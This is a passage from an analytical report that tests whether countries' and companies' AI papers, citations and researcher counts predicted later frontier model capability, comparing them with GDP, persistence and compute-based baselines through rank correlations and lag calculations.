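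The rankings differed sharply by measure. Microsoft had the most papers (14,550) and OpenAI the fewest (163), but OpenAI ranked first in average citations, with 125 per paper to Microsoft's 23. The three largest training runs by compute were OpenAI's GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵ operations), Google's PaLM 2 (7 × 10²⁴) and Anthropic's Claude 2 (4 × 10²⁴). Anthropic, founded in 2021, was too new to appear in the publication rankings.

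Ranking companies by number of papers would have been a poor forecast of frontier capability. It put OpenAI last and Microsoft first, though Microsoft's main role at the frontier has been as OpenAI's partner. The compute ranking did much better. Its top three companies are the same three that held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index at some point between September 2024 and June 2026. This is one comparison among a few companies, but the publication data could not have identified all three because Anthropic was missing.

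The Chinese companies Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth by number of papers, but both received far fewer citations per author than Google or Microsoft. SenseTime, a computer vision company, was the exception among Chinese companies, with 37 citations per author compared with Microsoft's 26.

The innovation count helps explain why papers don't give their authors a lasting lead. Google's innovations, not counting DeepMind's, appeared 55 times in the ten models, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. Three of the ten models were Chinese, so foreign competitors were already using Google's published ideas to build their models. Cottier and colleagues warn that their choice of innovations was somewhat arbitrary. They also left out GPT-4, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 because the developers had published too little about them.

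Databases also record small publishers least accurately. OpenAlex linked only 81 works to OpenAI, and Cottier and colleagues added 82 more by hand. They also removed a 2017 reprint of the paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom. OpenAlex had credited the reprint to OpenAI because one of the paper's authors had since moved there. It had 18,199 citations, almost as many as all of OpenAI's correctly attributed papers combined.

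### Later counts

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later equivalent. It compares five companies with six American universities, using fractional counting by author on 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The table shows its counts beside those of Cottier and colleagues, but the levels aren't comparable because the older study used whole counting and covered all of AI.

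| Developer | AI papers, 2010 to mid-2023 | Citations per paper | Generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 | 369 | 32 |
| Google | 10,094 | 43 | 969, with DeepMind | 72 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 | counted with Google | |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | not counted | | 62 | 131 |

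Google DeepMind published more papers than any university in the study, including Carnegie Mellon (878) and Stanford (828). OpenAI and Anthropic each published fewer than a sixth as many as New York University (411). OpenAI averaged about 12 papers a year and released 19 notable models in 2025.

The new counts have gaps too. OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected them from the company's website. They did not do the same for Meta, so its count of 64 is probably too low. They also noticed that the data omit OpenAI's paper on instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions), which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's citation total in the table, 17,709, by almost three quarters.

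A third ranking shows how much the results depend on the method. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts papers at leading AI conferences and puts Microsoft Research Asia first with 612, followed by Alibaba with 544. Microsoft Research Asia is in Beijing, but MacroPolo's pilot counted it as American. Google has only 57 papers, but it had the most NeurIPS authors of any institution in 2022, so the count probably misses many of its papers. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, although 21 papers were enough for a place.

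### The move to secrecy

In 2020 OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and described its training data. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its hardware, its training compute and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety.

The same year, Google decided to release AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its own products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which relies on a Washington Post report. One reason was a concern that Google's published research had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

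DeepMind produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, behind only Google and Meta, according to an analysis by the search company Zeta Alpha cited by the technology news site Sifted. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and assigned the combined unit, Google DeepMind, to build Gemini. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public research fell across their sample between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, though late indexing may account for part of the fall.

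In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had adopted stricter rules for publishing research. These included a six-month embargo on some papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newsletter ExoBrain quotes a researcher from the same report: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports the objection that such rules will slow progress for everyone.

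An embargo alone would lower a laboratory's publication count only temporarily. If a laboratory began in January to delay every paper by six months, it would publish half its usual number that year and its usual number in each later year. The count would stay lower only if managers blocked some papers entirely, and published counts can't yet show how often that happens at Google DeepMind.

Reports on the models themselves have also become less detailed. In April 2025 Fortune reported that Google had released its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and that a governance expert called the report "meager". Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training time for several of their largest models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably because the developers with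 the largest models stopped reporting them.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, named limits on publishing among his reasons for leaving OpenAI, and Meta's superintelligence laboratory has discussed keeping its most capable models closed, according to ExoBrain. In June 2026 The Information described a campaign by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, to keep researchers in universities and publishing openly, in response to frontier companies publishing less. Most of what outsiders know about the companies' internal rules comes from unnamed staff. The details missing from model reports are firmer evidence because anyone can check the reports.

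### Chinese developers and the national statistics

The leading Chinese developers still publish a lot about their best models. DeepSeek described the methods behind its V3 model in enough detail for outsiders to explain them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* lists three:

- multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model must keep in memory while it writes
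- an improved mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text
- multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict several pieces of text ahead.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tendency at other companies. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models from one family in 2024, and Z.ai and Moonshot moved from a mixed strategy to a more open one.

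Stanford HAI's chart of training data sizes reflects the difference. The models it labels from 2024 onwards include DeepSeek-V3, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The only American ones are Meta's Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. But Chinese openness has limits. Only 15 of the 95 notable models in 2025 came with training code, so at least half of the 30 Chinese ones did not.

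Jin and colleagues connect this openness to US export controls on chips. Open models let Chinese firms build on each other's work when access to foreign technology is uncertain, and government plans also promote open source. Around major US policy announcements, Chinese developers copied language-model code for their own use much more often than before, while American developers hardly changed. This is a correlation, and Chinese plans encouraged openness before the strictest controls. Openness also has a simpler commercial explanation, since a company behind the frontier gives away less by publishing its methods than the leader would, and it gains users and reputation. If so, trailing in capability makes a country's companies publish more, whereas forecasters who use publication data assume that more publishing indicates greater capability.

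How much developers publish hardly affects a country's total number of papers. Even a hundred extra technical reports would add about 0.2% to the roughly 46,000 AI papers that Stanford HAI credits to China for 2024. Publishing could matter a great deal for the most-cited papers, though. The United States had 46 of the top 100 in 2024, and China had 41. If six of the Chinese papers were reports on open models, and their developers had kept those reports private, six other papers would have entered the top 100. If those six came from each country in proportion to its existing entries, the United States would have had about 49 papers and China 37 or 38. The American lead would have been about 11 instead of 5, even though both countries' models were the same.

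Researchers generally cite the models they use. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in the United States and China write about Chinese open models at similar rates, and that company researchers in both countries refer to each other's models. American patents, however, often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Llama but almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance rules explain this. Releasing open models therefore probably raises China's standing in citation data but does little for it in American patent data.

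Researchers also cite closed models, so American developers can still collect citations when they keep their methods secret. OpenAI, for example, averages 278 citations per paper. But a database can count citations to a report only if it includes that report. Anthropic had the highest-scoring model in mid-August 2026, and if OpenAlex still has no papers under its name, the company adds nothing to the American share in OpenAlex statistics. The NeurIPS talent series has a similar gap, because a researcher whose employer stops submitting papers drops out of the American count without having moved.

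### The hiring pool

Defenders of research indicators can still argue that academic papers measure the pool of people companies hire from, even if the companies publish nothing. Companies do hire from universities. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study in which a quarter of the AI researchers at five leading research institutions moved to industry. Strauss and colleagues describe constant movement in both directions and add that academics often establish the basic ideas that companies refine. The Information reports that AI laboratories are now hiring away many professors, including economists and philosophers.

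These facts show that the pool is useful, but the reply holds only if countries with larger pools build better models, and there are reasons to doubt that. In the data of Cottier and colleagues, OpenAI averaged only 31 publishing authors a year, yet it reached the largest training run in the world. It surely employed many more engineers than that, but the United States has thousands of active AI researchers, so the size of the national pool probably did not hold OpenAI's competitors back. The pool could be a limit in a small country, where a single company might need to hire most of the qualified people.

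The talent pool is also international. About two-thirds of the NeurIPS authors who work in the United States earned their first degree in another country, so counts of papers from Chinese universities partly measure the future staff of American companies. Developers also hire from each other. Anthropic's early team included many former OpenAI employees, which university statistics would not have predicted.

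Better evidence would come from tracing where the people credited on reports about leading models had worked and published in the five years before joining the developer. If the hiring-pool argument is right, most of them published at universities in the developer's country, and countries with growing academic output supply more of them a few years later. If most came from rival companies, from abroad or without any publications, that would count heavily against the argument.

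The argument also implies a delay between publishing and contributing to a frontier model, so it can be tested at the national level. A doctoral student who published in 2022 might join a developer in 2025 and contribute to a model in 2026. China's share of NeurIPS authors rose by about 13 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, so on this timetable most of the effect on its frontier lag should appear between 2026 and 2029. A shorter lag in those years would support the argument only if the forecast from academic data had beaten the persistence baseline and easier access to chips could not explain the change.

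For now, forecasters who want to measure the pool of researchers should count only authors at universities, because total counts also depend on how much companies let their researchers publish. The American total can fall because a few companies tightened their publication rules, even if universities trained as many people as before.

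## Testing earlier indicators against later capability

No published study seems to have tested whether a country's earlier papers, citations or researchers predict its later frontier capability. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda from 2020, listed as open questions which indicators, such as talent, compute or investment, are most useful and how to judge them.

Hung comes closest to testing whether earlier indicators predict later capability, but he compared publication shares only with one another. He ran Granger tests, which check whether the past of one series improves a forecast of another beyond what the second series' own past allows, as a leading indicator must. The tests covered twelve pairings of China, the United States, the European Union and India. Past American shares helped to predict Chinese ones (p = 0.017), and past EU shares helped to predict American ones (p =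 0.039). Chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 results below 0.05 in twelve tests, and neither result passes the stricter threshold of 0.0042 that corrects for the number of tests. Hung calls publications a leading indicator of technological capability in his introduction, but he says in his conclusion that he did not examine that link.

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes Stanford's national index, a composite score that combines papers, citations and patents with the number of notable models a country has produced. Because the index already counts models, testing it against later models would be partly circular.

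### The rules of a backtest

The rough backtest below uses published figures to compare indicator values for the end of 2019 and the end of 2022 with results from 2023 to 2026. It uses four research rankings and covers 13 countries: the United States, China, Britain, Germany, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

- **Conference papers, 2019.** ActuIA's *AI Research Rankings 2019* (2019) reproduces a ranking that the investor Gleb Chuvpilo compiled from 2,200 papers at NeurIPS and ICML. The top 20 countries' scores add up to about 2,144, so this is almost certainly a fractional count.
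- **AI papers, 2020.** These are Hung's shares. They are a year too late for a strict test, and he gives none for Switzerland, Israel or the Emirates, which therefore tie for last place.
- **AI papers, 2013 to 2022.** *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023) lists the ten most productive countries. The five of the 13 that are not on the list tie for last.
- **Top-cited share, 2019 to 2023.** ASPI lists the top ten countries by share of highly cited machine learning papers. The window runs a year past the end of 2022, which gives this ranking a small unfair advantage.

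The test includes no conference ranking for 2022. The order at the top had probably not changed, because *Who is leading the AI talent and technology race?* (Zavrel, 2021) also put the United States, China and Britain in the first three places at NeurIPS 2021.

All of these figures differ from what a forecaster would have seen at the time. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) gave China 28% of the world's AI papers in 2018, while Hung's later download from a different database gives it 20.6% in 2020. The problem is worse for citation counts, because papers keep gaining citations for years, and ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* warns that its recent citation data are probably incomplete. These differences affect ranks less than shares, which is one reason to use ranks.

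The first outcome is whether a country's best home-based developer was less than 12 months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in mid-August 2026. The lag is counted from when the frontier first passed that developer's best score. The test also uses cutoffs of 6 and 24 months. The second outcome is each country's number of notable models in 2025. The rank correlations use this outcome because too few countries have ECI scores for a full ranking.

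The research rankings have to predict better than two simple baselines. One, the persistence baseline, ranks countries by how many significant AI systems they produced in 2022, according to the AI Index. Vaintrob, in an overview for the AI safety course provider BlueDot, reports 16 for the United States, 8 for Britain and 3 for China, followed by Canada and Germany, then France, India, Russia and Singapore. The last two groups are each in alphabetical order, which suggests ties. This baseline has an advantage because its data are three years newer than the 2019 rankings.

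The other alternative is GDP. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) cites research which found that national AI readiness indices correlate closely with wealth and quality of government, so we cannot assume the indices add any information beyond income. The same may be true of paper counts.

### Ranks and correlations

The table gives each country's rank among the 13. Tied countries share the average of the places they occupy.

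| Country | Conference papers 2019 | AI papers 2020 | AI papers 2013–22 | Top-cited 2019–23 | Systems 2022 | GDP 2022 | Notable models 2025 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 (1) |
| China | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 30 (2) |
| South Korea | 9 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 9 | 5 (3) |
| Britain | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 (5) |
| Canada | 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4.5 | 8 | 1 (5) |
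| France | 4 | 7 | 11 | 10.5 | 7 | 7 | 1 (5) |
| Germany | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 4 | 0 (10) |
| India | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 0 (10) |
| Japan | 8 | 6 | 7 | 10.5 | 11 | 3 | 0 (10) |
| Switzerland | 7 | 12 | 11 | 10.5 | 11 | 10 | 0 (10) |
| Israel | 10 | 12 | 11 | 10.5 | 11 | 11 | 0 (10) |
| Singapore | 12 | 10 | 11 | 10.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 (10) |
| United Arab Emirates | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10.5 | 11 | 12 | 0 (10) |

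Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of countries and dᵢ is the difference between country i's two ranks. With many ties, as here, one has to use the longer form, which is the ordinary correlation between the ranks. The average rank among 13 countries is 7, so

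ρ = Σ(xᵢ − 7)(yᵢ − 7) / √(Σ(xᵢ − 7)² × Σ(yᵢ − 7)²),

where xᵢ is the country's rank on the indicator and yᵢ its rank on the outcome. For conference papers in 2019, this gives 125 / √(182 × 152) = 0.75.

A high ρ isn't enough, because a leading indicator has to add something to the outcome's own past. Partial correlation is a simple way to check. If r is the indicator's correlation with the outcome, b the baseline's correlation with the outcome, and c the indicator's correlation with the baseline, then

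partial correlation = (r − b × c) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)).

| Ranking | All 13 countries | Without the US and China | All 13, allowing for 2022 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers 2019 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Top-cited share 2019–23 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| AI papers 2013–22 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Systems 2022 (persistence) | 0.59 | 0.30 | |
| AI papers 2020 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| GDP 2022 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

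Conference papers did best on all three tests, although their data were the oldest. Paper counts did about as well as persistence, and the 2020 count was hardly better than GDP.

The differences between these correlations are much smaller than the uncertainty in them. With 13 countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9 for the conference ranking's correlation of 0.75, and from about −0.1 to 0.8 for GDP's 0.48. The United States and China also account for much of the correlations, because almost every measure of size ranks them in the top two. Among the other 11 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none does. The conference ranking's partial correlation of 0.57 is just below its significance threshold of 0.58.

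Still, the conference ranking could plausibly do better, because NeurIPS and ICML publish the kind of machine learning that led to today's models, whereas general counts also include the power-grid papers. The ranking also captured the big company laboratories, which published freely in 2019. Google alone scored 167.3, nearly as much as all of China at 184.5.

The same data would have misled a forecaster trying to predict which companies would lead. The five highest-ranked companies were Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon. OpenAI was not in the top 20, where the last company scored 3.5, and Anthropic did not exist yet. The ranking correctly put the United States first, but because of work by companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, which later led.

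The results also depend on which country Google DeepMind is assigned to. Crediting Britain with Google's notable models of 2025 would raise the correlation to 0.79 for the conference ranking and 0.67 for the persistence baseline.

### Hits, false alarms and misses

For the threshold test, suppose a forecaster names the top three countries in each ranking. A hit is a named country that succeeds, a false alarm is a named country that fails, and a miss is a country that succeeds but was not named.

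In mid-August 2026 the American lag was zero by definition, China's was a little over five months, and France's was about 20 months. No other country had a home-based developer within 24 months, unless Google DeepMind counts as British. Countries without an ECI score count as failures, which may understate South Korea's capability.

If a country can trail the frontier by up to 12 months and still count as a success, the successes are the United States and China. All six rankings, including GDP, have both in the top three, so each scores two hits, one false alarm and no misses. The false alarm is India for the paper and citation rankings, Britain for conference papers and persistence, and Japan for GDP. The result is the same with a 6-month limit, but only because the test uses a single date. China's lag averaged seven months over the previous year and a half, so if the test used that average,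 the United States would be the only success. With a 24-month limit, France also counts as a success, and every ranking misses it.

So with three countries named per ranking, the research indicators cannot be told apart from GDP. Separating them requires different rules, so the next table shows the results of counting Google DeepMind as British, letting the forecaster name four countries at 24 months, or both. Each cell gives hits, false alarms and misses, in that order.

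| Ranking | Three names, 12 months, DeepMind American | Three names, 12 months, DeepMind British | Four names, 24 months, DeepMind American | Four names, 24 months, DeepMind British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers 2019 | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| AI papers 2020 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| AI papers 2013–22 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Top-cited share 2019–23 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
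| Systems 2022 (persistence) | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
| GDP 2022 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |

Whether conference papers predicted better than GDP depends on the column. In the last column, conference papers in 2019 identified all four countries that were within two years of the frontier in 2026, with no false alarms, while GDP identified only two. In the first column, conference papers predicted no better than GDP.

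The citation result depends almost as much on such choices. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024) covers journal articles with citations up to 2022 and attributes 45% of the highly cited ones to the United States, 16% to China, 13% to Britain and 6.9% to Germany. Using this ranking instead of ASPI's would put Britain in third place instead of India. If Google DeepMind is also counted as British, citations would score three hits and no errors at 12 months.

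### Many papers: India and Germany

India is the clearest false positive for paper counts. It ranks third in both paper rankings and in top-cited share, but 11th in conference papers, and it doesn't appear in Stanford HAI's chart of notable models for 2025. ETO counts 118,729 Indian AI articles from 2017 to 2022, averaging 11.6 citations each, compared with 22.1 for Chinese articles and 42.8 for American ones.

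Counting talent by country of origin is also misleading. China Banking News reports that 8% of the top researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 study came from India, the fourth-largest share after China, the United States and Europe. Yet researchers working in India produced only 17.1 of the 2,200 conference papers that year, or 0.8%. The country where researchers work is the better guide to capability here.

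Germany is a harder case because it did reasonably well on all of these indicators. It ranked fourth in AI papers in 2020 and sixth in conference papers, and it tied for fourth in significant systems in 2022. In 2025 it had 48,520 AI authors and inventors, more than Britain or France. Yet Stanford HAI counts only two European notable models in 2025, one British and one French, and no single indicator here explains why Germany had none.

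Growth rates would have made the error worse. Zavrel calculated how much the number of NeurIPS papers from each country grew in 2021, when the conference as a whole grew by 22%. Germany's rose by 83%, Singapore's by 77%, China's by 63%, Canada's by 58% and South Korea's by 50%. For these five countries, the correlation between growth in 2021 and notable models in 2025 is −0.67. A sample of five is too small to prove much, but rapid growth in a country's NeurIPS papers did not guarantee that it would produce a notable model.

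### Many researchers per head: Switzerland and Singapore

Switzerland and Singapore have about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, the highest rates in the world, compared with 65 in the United States. Neither has a notable model in the 2025 chart. The AI Index (2019) named Singapore, Switzerland, Australia, Israel, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as countries with many deep learning papers per person, and none of the six is in the 2025 chart.

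Rankings of countries by papers per person can differ between sources, so they are uncertain even as descriptions of research output. Technion's *25th Worldwide in AI Research* (2019), a news item from the Israeli university, ranks Israel second in the world, behind the United States, in conference papers per person. Dividing the scores that ActuIA published by population gives a different order, with Switzerland at about 6.9 papers per million people, Israel at 4.8 and the United States at 3.8.

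A more basic problem with per-head rates is that a leading model costs roughly the same wherever a company builds it. Building one takes good researchers and a very large number of chips, and a small country needs as many of both as a large one. In 2019, Switzerland produced about a third as many conference papers as Google. Per-head rates are useful for judging a university system, but they probably don't belong in a forecast of frontier capability.

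### South Korea

South Korea is the strongest example in favor of publication data. It had no significant system in the 2022 list, so a forecast that assumed no change would have put it level with Japan and Israel. In 2025 it had five notable models, more than any country except the United States and China.

Publication data gave some indication of South Korea's later capability. *An Ensemble Approach* found that the country's annual AI output almost sextupled between 2013 and 2022, and that it ranked fourth over the period. ASPI ranked it fifth among the 13 countries for top-cited papers. Headcounts gave no such indication, as Stanford HAI's figures for 2025 show only 5,960 AI authors and inventors in South Korea, fewer than in Singapore or Switzerland.

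The result depends heavily on South Korea. Across all 13 countries, AI paper counts from 2013 to 2022 have a slightly higher correlation than the persistence baseline, 0.61 against 0.59. Without South Korea, the correlation for paper counts falls to 0.55 and the baseline's rises to 0.80.

Four of Korea's five notable models came from LG AI Research. If LG had decided in 2021 not to invest in large models, Korea would have published almost the same number of papers but would have had one notable model instead of five.

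### France and the United Arab Emirates

France's share of the world's AI papers fell from 3.8% in 2015 to 2.4% in 2020 and 1.7% in 2025, and it was not among the top ten countries for papers from 2013 to 2022 or for top-cited machine learning work. But it ranked fourth in conference papers in 2019, ahead of Canada and Germany, which is the main reason the conference ranking does better than the paper counts at 24 months.

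France counts as a success at 12 months in a backtest that ends in May 2025, but as a failure in one that ends in August 2026. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 in the version of the scores that Epoch AI published at the end of that year. The frontier had passed that level with o1-mini in September 2024, so the French lag was eight months. By April 2026, when Mistral released its next model with a higher score, the lag was 16 months. The eight-month figure is also doubtful, because Epoch AI's range for Mistral Medium 3 runs from 124.9 to 136.5. At the bottom of that range, the model was no better than GPT-4, which was then 26 months old.

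The United Arab Emirates came last of the 13 countries in conference papers in 2019, with a score of 2.3, less than half of Saudi Arabia's. Nobody using research indicators would have expected it to come close to the frontier. But in September 2023 its Falcon-180B reached a level that the frontier had passed by the release of GPT-4 six months earlier. If no model had reached that level before September 2022, the Emirates were within 12 months of the frontier for a time.

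They did not stay there. A rich government can evidently buy entry without much of a research base, which is a point in favour of compute and money as predictors, but keeping up seems harder.

The Emirates also show how sensitive the correlations are to missing data. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models for 2025, but the countries in its chart add up to only 89. At least six models therefore came from countries the chart leaves out or have no recorded country. If three of them were Emirati, the conference ranking's correlation with the outcome would fall from 0.75 to 0.50, about the same as GDP's.

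### China's rise over time

A comparison of 13 countries at one date gives little evidence about timing. Only China has a usable time series, which allows two checks.

China's share of conference authors rose before its lag behind the frontier narrowed. The share MacroPolo measured more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024 and was four months for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

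The share of authors rose before the lag narrowed, but so did almost everything else that grew in China between 2019 and 2022. There is no good measure of the lag before GPT-4, so nobody knows whether it was narrowing, widening or flat while the share of authors rose. The 14-month peak in the lag also reflects how unusual GPT-4 was. It stayed at the top for a year, long enough for Chinese developers to fall far behind that one model and then catch up with it.

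The period since then is a better test because data exist for both author share and lag. In the Carnegie Endowment figures, China's share of authors kept rising, to 41% in 2025. If more authors meant a shorter lag, the lag should have kept shrinking. Chinese developers took 7, 9, 8, 6 and 7 months to match the capability levels that American models set from o1 onwards. A forecast that the rising share of authors would push the lag below DeepSeek-R1's four months would have been wrong all five times. A forecast that each lag would equal the previous one would have been off by an average of 1.8 months. The lag might have grown without the new researchers, as American companies were spending far more on compute, but the author data are not enough to establish that.

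China's lead in authors in 2025 had not brought a lead in models by mid-August 2026. This is weak evidence against the indicator, since the conference took place in December 2025 and doctoral students need years to become senior staff at a developer. China's older leads, in paper counts and in the most-cited 10% of papers, are stronger evidence, since they had not led to a frontier model by August 2026 either.

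Analysts at the time drew different conclusions from such data, depending on which figure they trusted. The South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* reported that China had 27.6% of AI conference papers in 2021 and the United States 16.9%, but that American papers received 29.5% of conference citations and Chinese papers 15.3%. Zavrel looked at growth and described China as a good second and catching up fast. Vaintrob, writing after the release of GPT-4, put more weight on citations and chips. She concluded that the United States and its allies would probably keep their advantage and that many assessments overstated China's importance.

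The United States has kept the lead, as Vaintrob expected, but China's lag then fell by about half, which fits Zavrel's description better. Neither gave a number for the gap, so it's hard to say who was more accurate.

### Small samples and hindsight

Two countries clearly pass the threshold test, and one of them, the United States, was already leading. Even if an indicator correctly named both, its true hit rate could be as low as 22% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. If it named one out of one, the true rate could be as low as 5%.

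Even this is too generous, because an indicator should be compared with the baseline and shows its value only where the two disagree. If they are equally good, each is equally likely to be right in a disagreement, so the indicator would have to be right six times out of six to reach the 5% level in a two-sided test. The top three countries for conference papers in 2019 and for significant systems in 2022 are the same, so there are no disagreements at 12 months. Countries join the leading group so rarely that six useful cases could take decades to accumulate.

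Adding countries would provide more cases, but the choice of countries also matters. France, South Korea and the Emirates are on the list partly because they later built models that people noticed. Australia, Iran and Italy are in ASPI's top ten for highly cited machine learning papers, but none is in the 2025 chart. A sample chosen in 2019, before the outcome was known, might well have included them.

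The perfect score in the last column of the hits table shows the effect of searching through many tests. A ranking that had the United States and China in its top four and ordered the other 11 countries at random would put Britain and France in the remaining two places one time in 55. The table has six rankings, and if they were independent, the chance that at least one would be perfect is about 10%. Each ranking can also be tested in 12 ways, using three thresholds, two numbers of names and two codings of Google DeepMind. Anyone who runs all 72 tests and reports the best one will usually have an impressive result.

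With hindsight, an analyst can get an even more persuasive result from the US–China data by comparing the ratio of the American to the Chinese share of NeurIPS authors with the ratio of American to Chinese models three years later.

| Conference | American authors per Chinese author | Three years later | American models per Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.4 | 2022 | 5.3 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 2025 | 1.7 |
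| 2025 | 0.83 | 2028 | ? |

The fit is almost exact, and it holds roughly for the year in between. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024, a ratio of 2.7, and linear interpolation between the two conferences gives an author ratio of about 2.3 for 2021.

There are good reasons to doubt this fit. The three-year delay was chosen because it fits, and a two-year delay would have predicted a ratio of 1.7 for 2024 instead of 2.7. Any two series that fall over the same years will line up at some delay. The 2022 ratio is based on only three Chinese systems, and a fourth would have changed it from 5.3 to 4. The two model counts also come from different editions of the AI Index, which use different lists. Finally, the model ratio is not a measure of frontier capability, since it fell from 2.7 to 1.7 in a year when the Chinese lag hardly changed.

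One virtue of the rule is that nobody can adjust its prediction afterwards. It predicts that China will produce about 1.2 notable models for each American one in 2028, whereas under the persistence baseline the United States would still produce about 1.7 for each Chinese one.

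## Computing power and investment as predictors

In the backtest, the research rankings did little better than GDP or a forecast of no change. The usual alternative predictors are compute (the processing power that developers use to train and run models) and the money that pays for it. A company needs both before it can train a model. Papers about the model often come out after training, and citations come later still, so data center construction and chip orders should be earlier indicators than publications.

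### From a building site to a model

Building the data centre is usually the slowest step. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), the large sites that Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. Epoch AI measures from when satellite images or permits show land clearing to the first sign of a working building. If the only evidence is a finished roof, it assumes another 150 days for fitting racks and networks.

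Access to power often determines how soon a data centre can open. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and finds that speed matters more than electricity prices or taxes. A one-year delay costs an American site more than $500 million over its life, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Their full paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gives typical waits for a grid connection of one to three years in the United States, five to seven in Britain, and up to ten in the Netherlands. American operators often avoid the wait by installing gas turbines, which take one to two years to obtain.

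In its work on Huawei, described below, Epoch AI assumes four months between the sale of a chip and its first use. Chip sales therefore give forecasters a few months' notice of new compute, while construction gives a year or more.

The last two steps, training and release, are poorly documented because developers rarely publish when a training run began or ended. If training and testing take six months, a data centre that breaks ground in January 2027 and opens 20 months later would contribute to a model released in early 2029.

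Computing power is a less certain predictor when it is estimated from announced data center completion dates. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports a satellite analysis that found several large American projects would miss their 2026 deadlines by more than three months. Three months is almost half the usual gap between American and Chinese models, so a forecast of that gap should use satellite evidence of construction progress, not press releases.

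### Converting a compute gap into months

Suppose the leading country has C units of compute today, its compute grows by a factor g each year, and it has R times as much as the follower. The follower has C/R. The leader had C/gᵀ units T years ago. Setting the two equal gives gᵀ = R, so

lag = ln R / ln g.

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. That makes R about 7.2. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's total capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year. The lag is then

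ln 7.2 / ln 2.6 = 1.97 / 0.96 = 2.07 years,

or about 25 months. The result depends on the growth rate. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gives a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, and this would shorten the lag to 20 months. Faster growth means a shorter lag because the leader passed the follower's present level more recently.

Better training methods have the same effect. If developers need a times less compute each year to get the same result, effective compute grows by g × a, and

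lag = ln R / (ln g + ln a).

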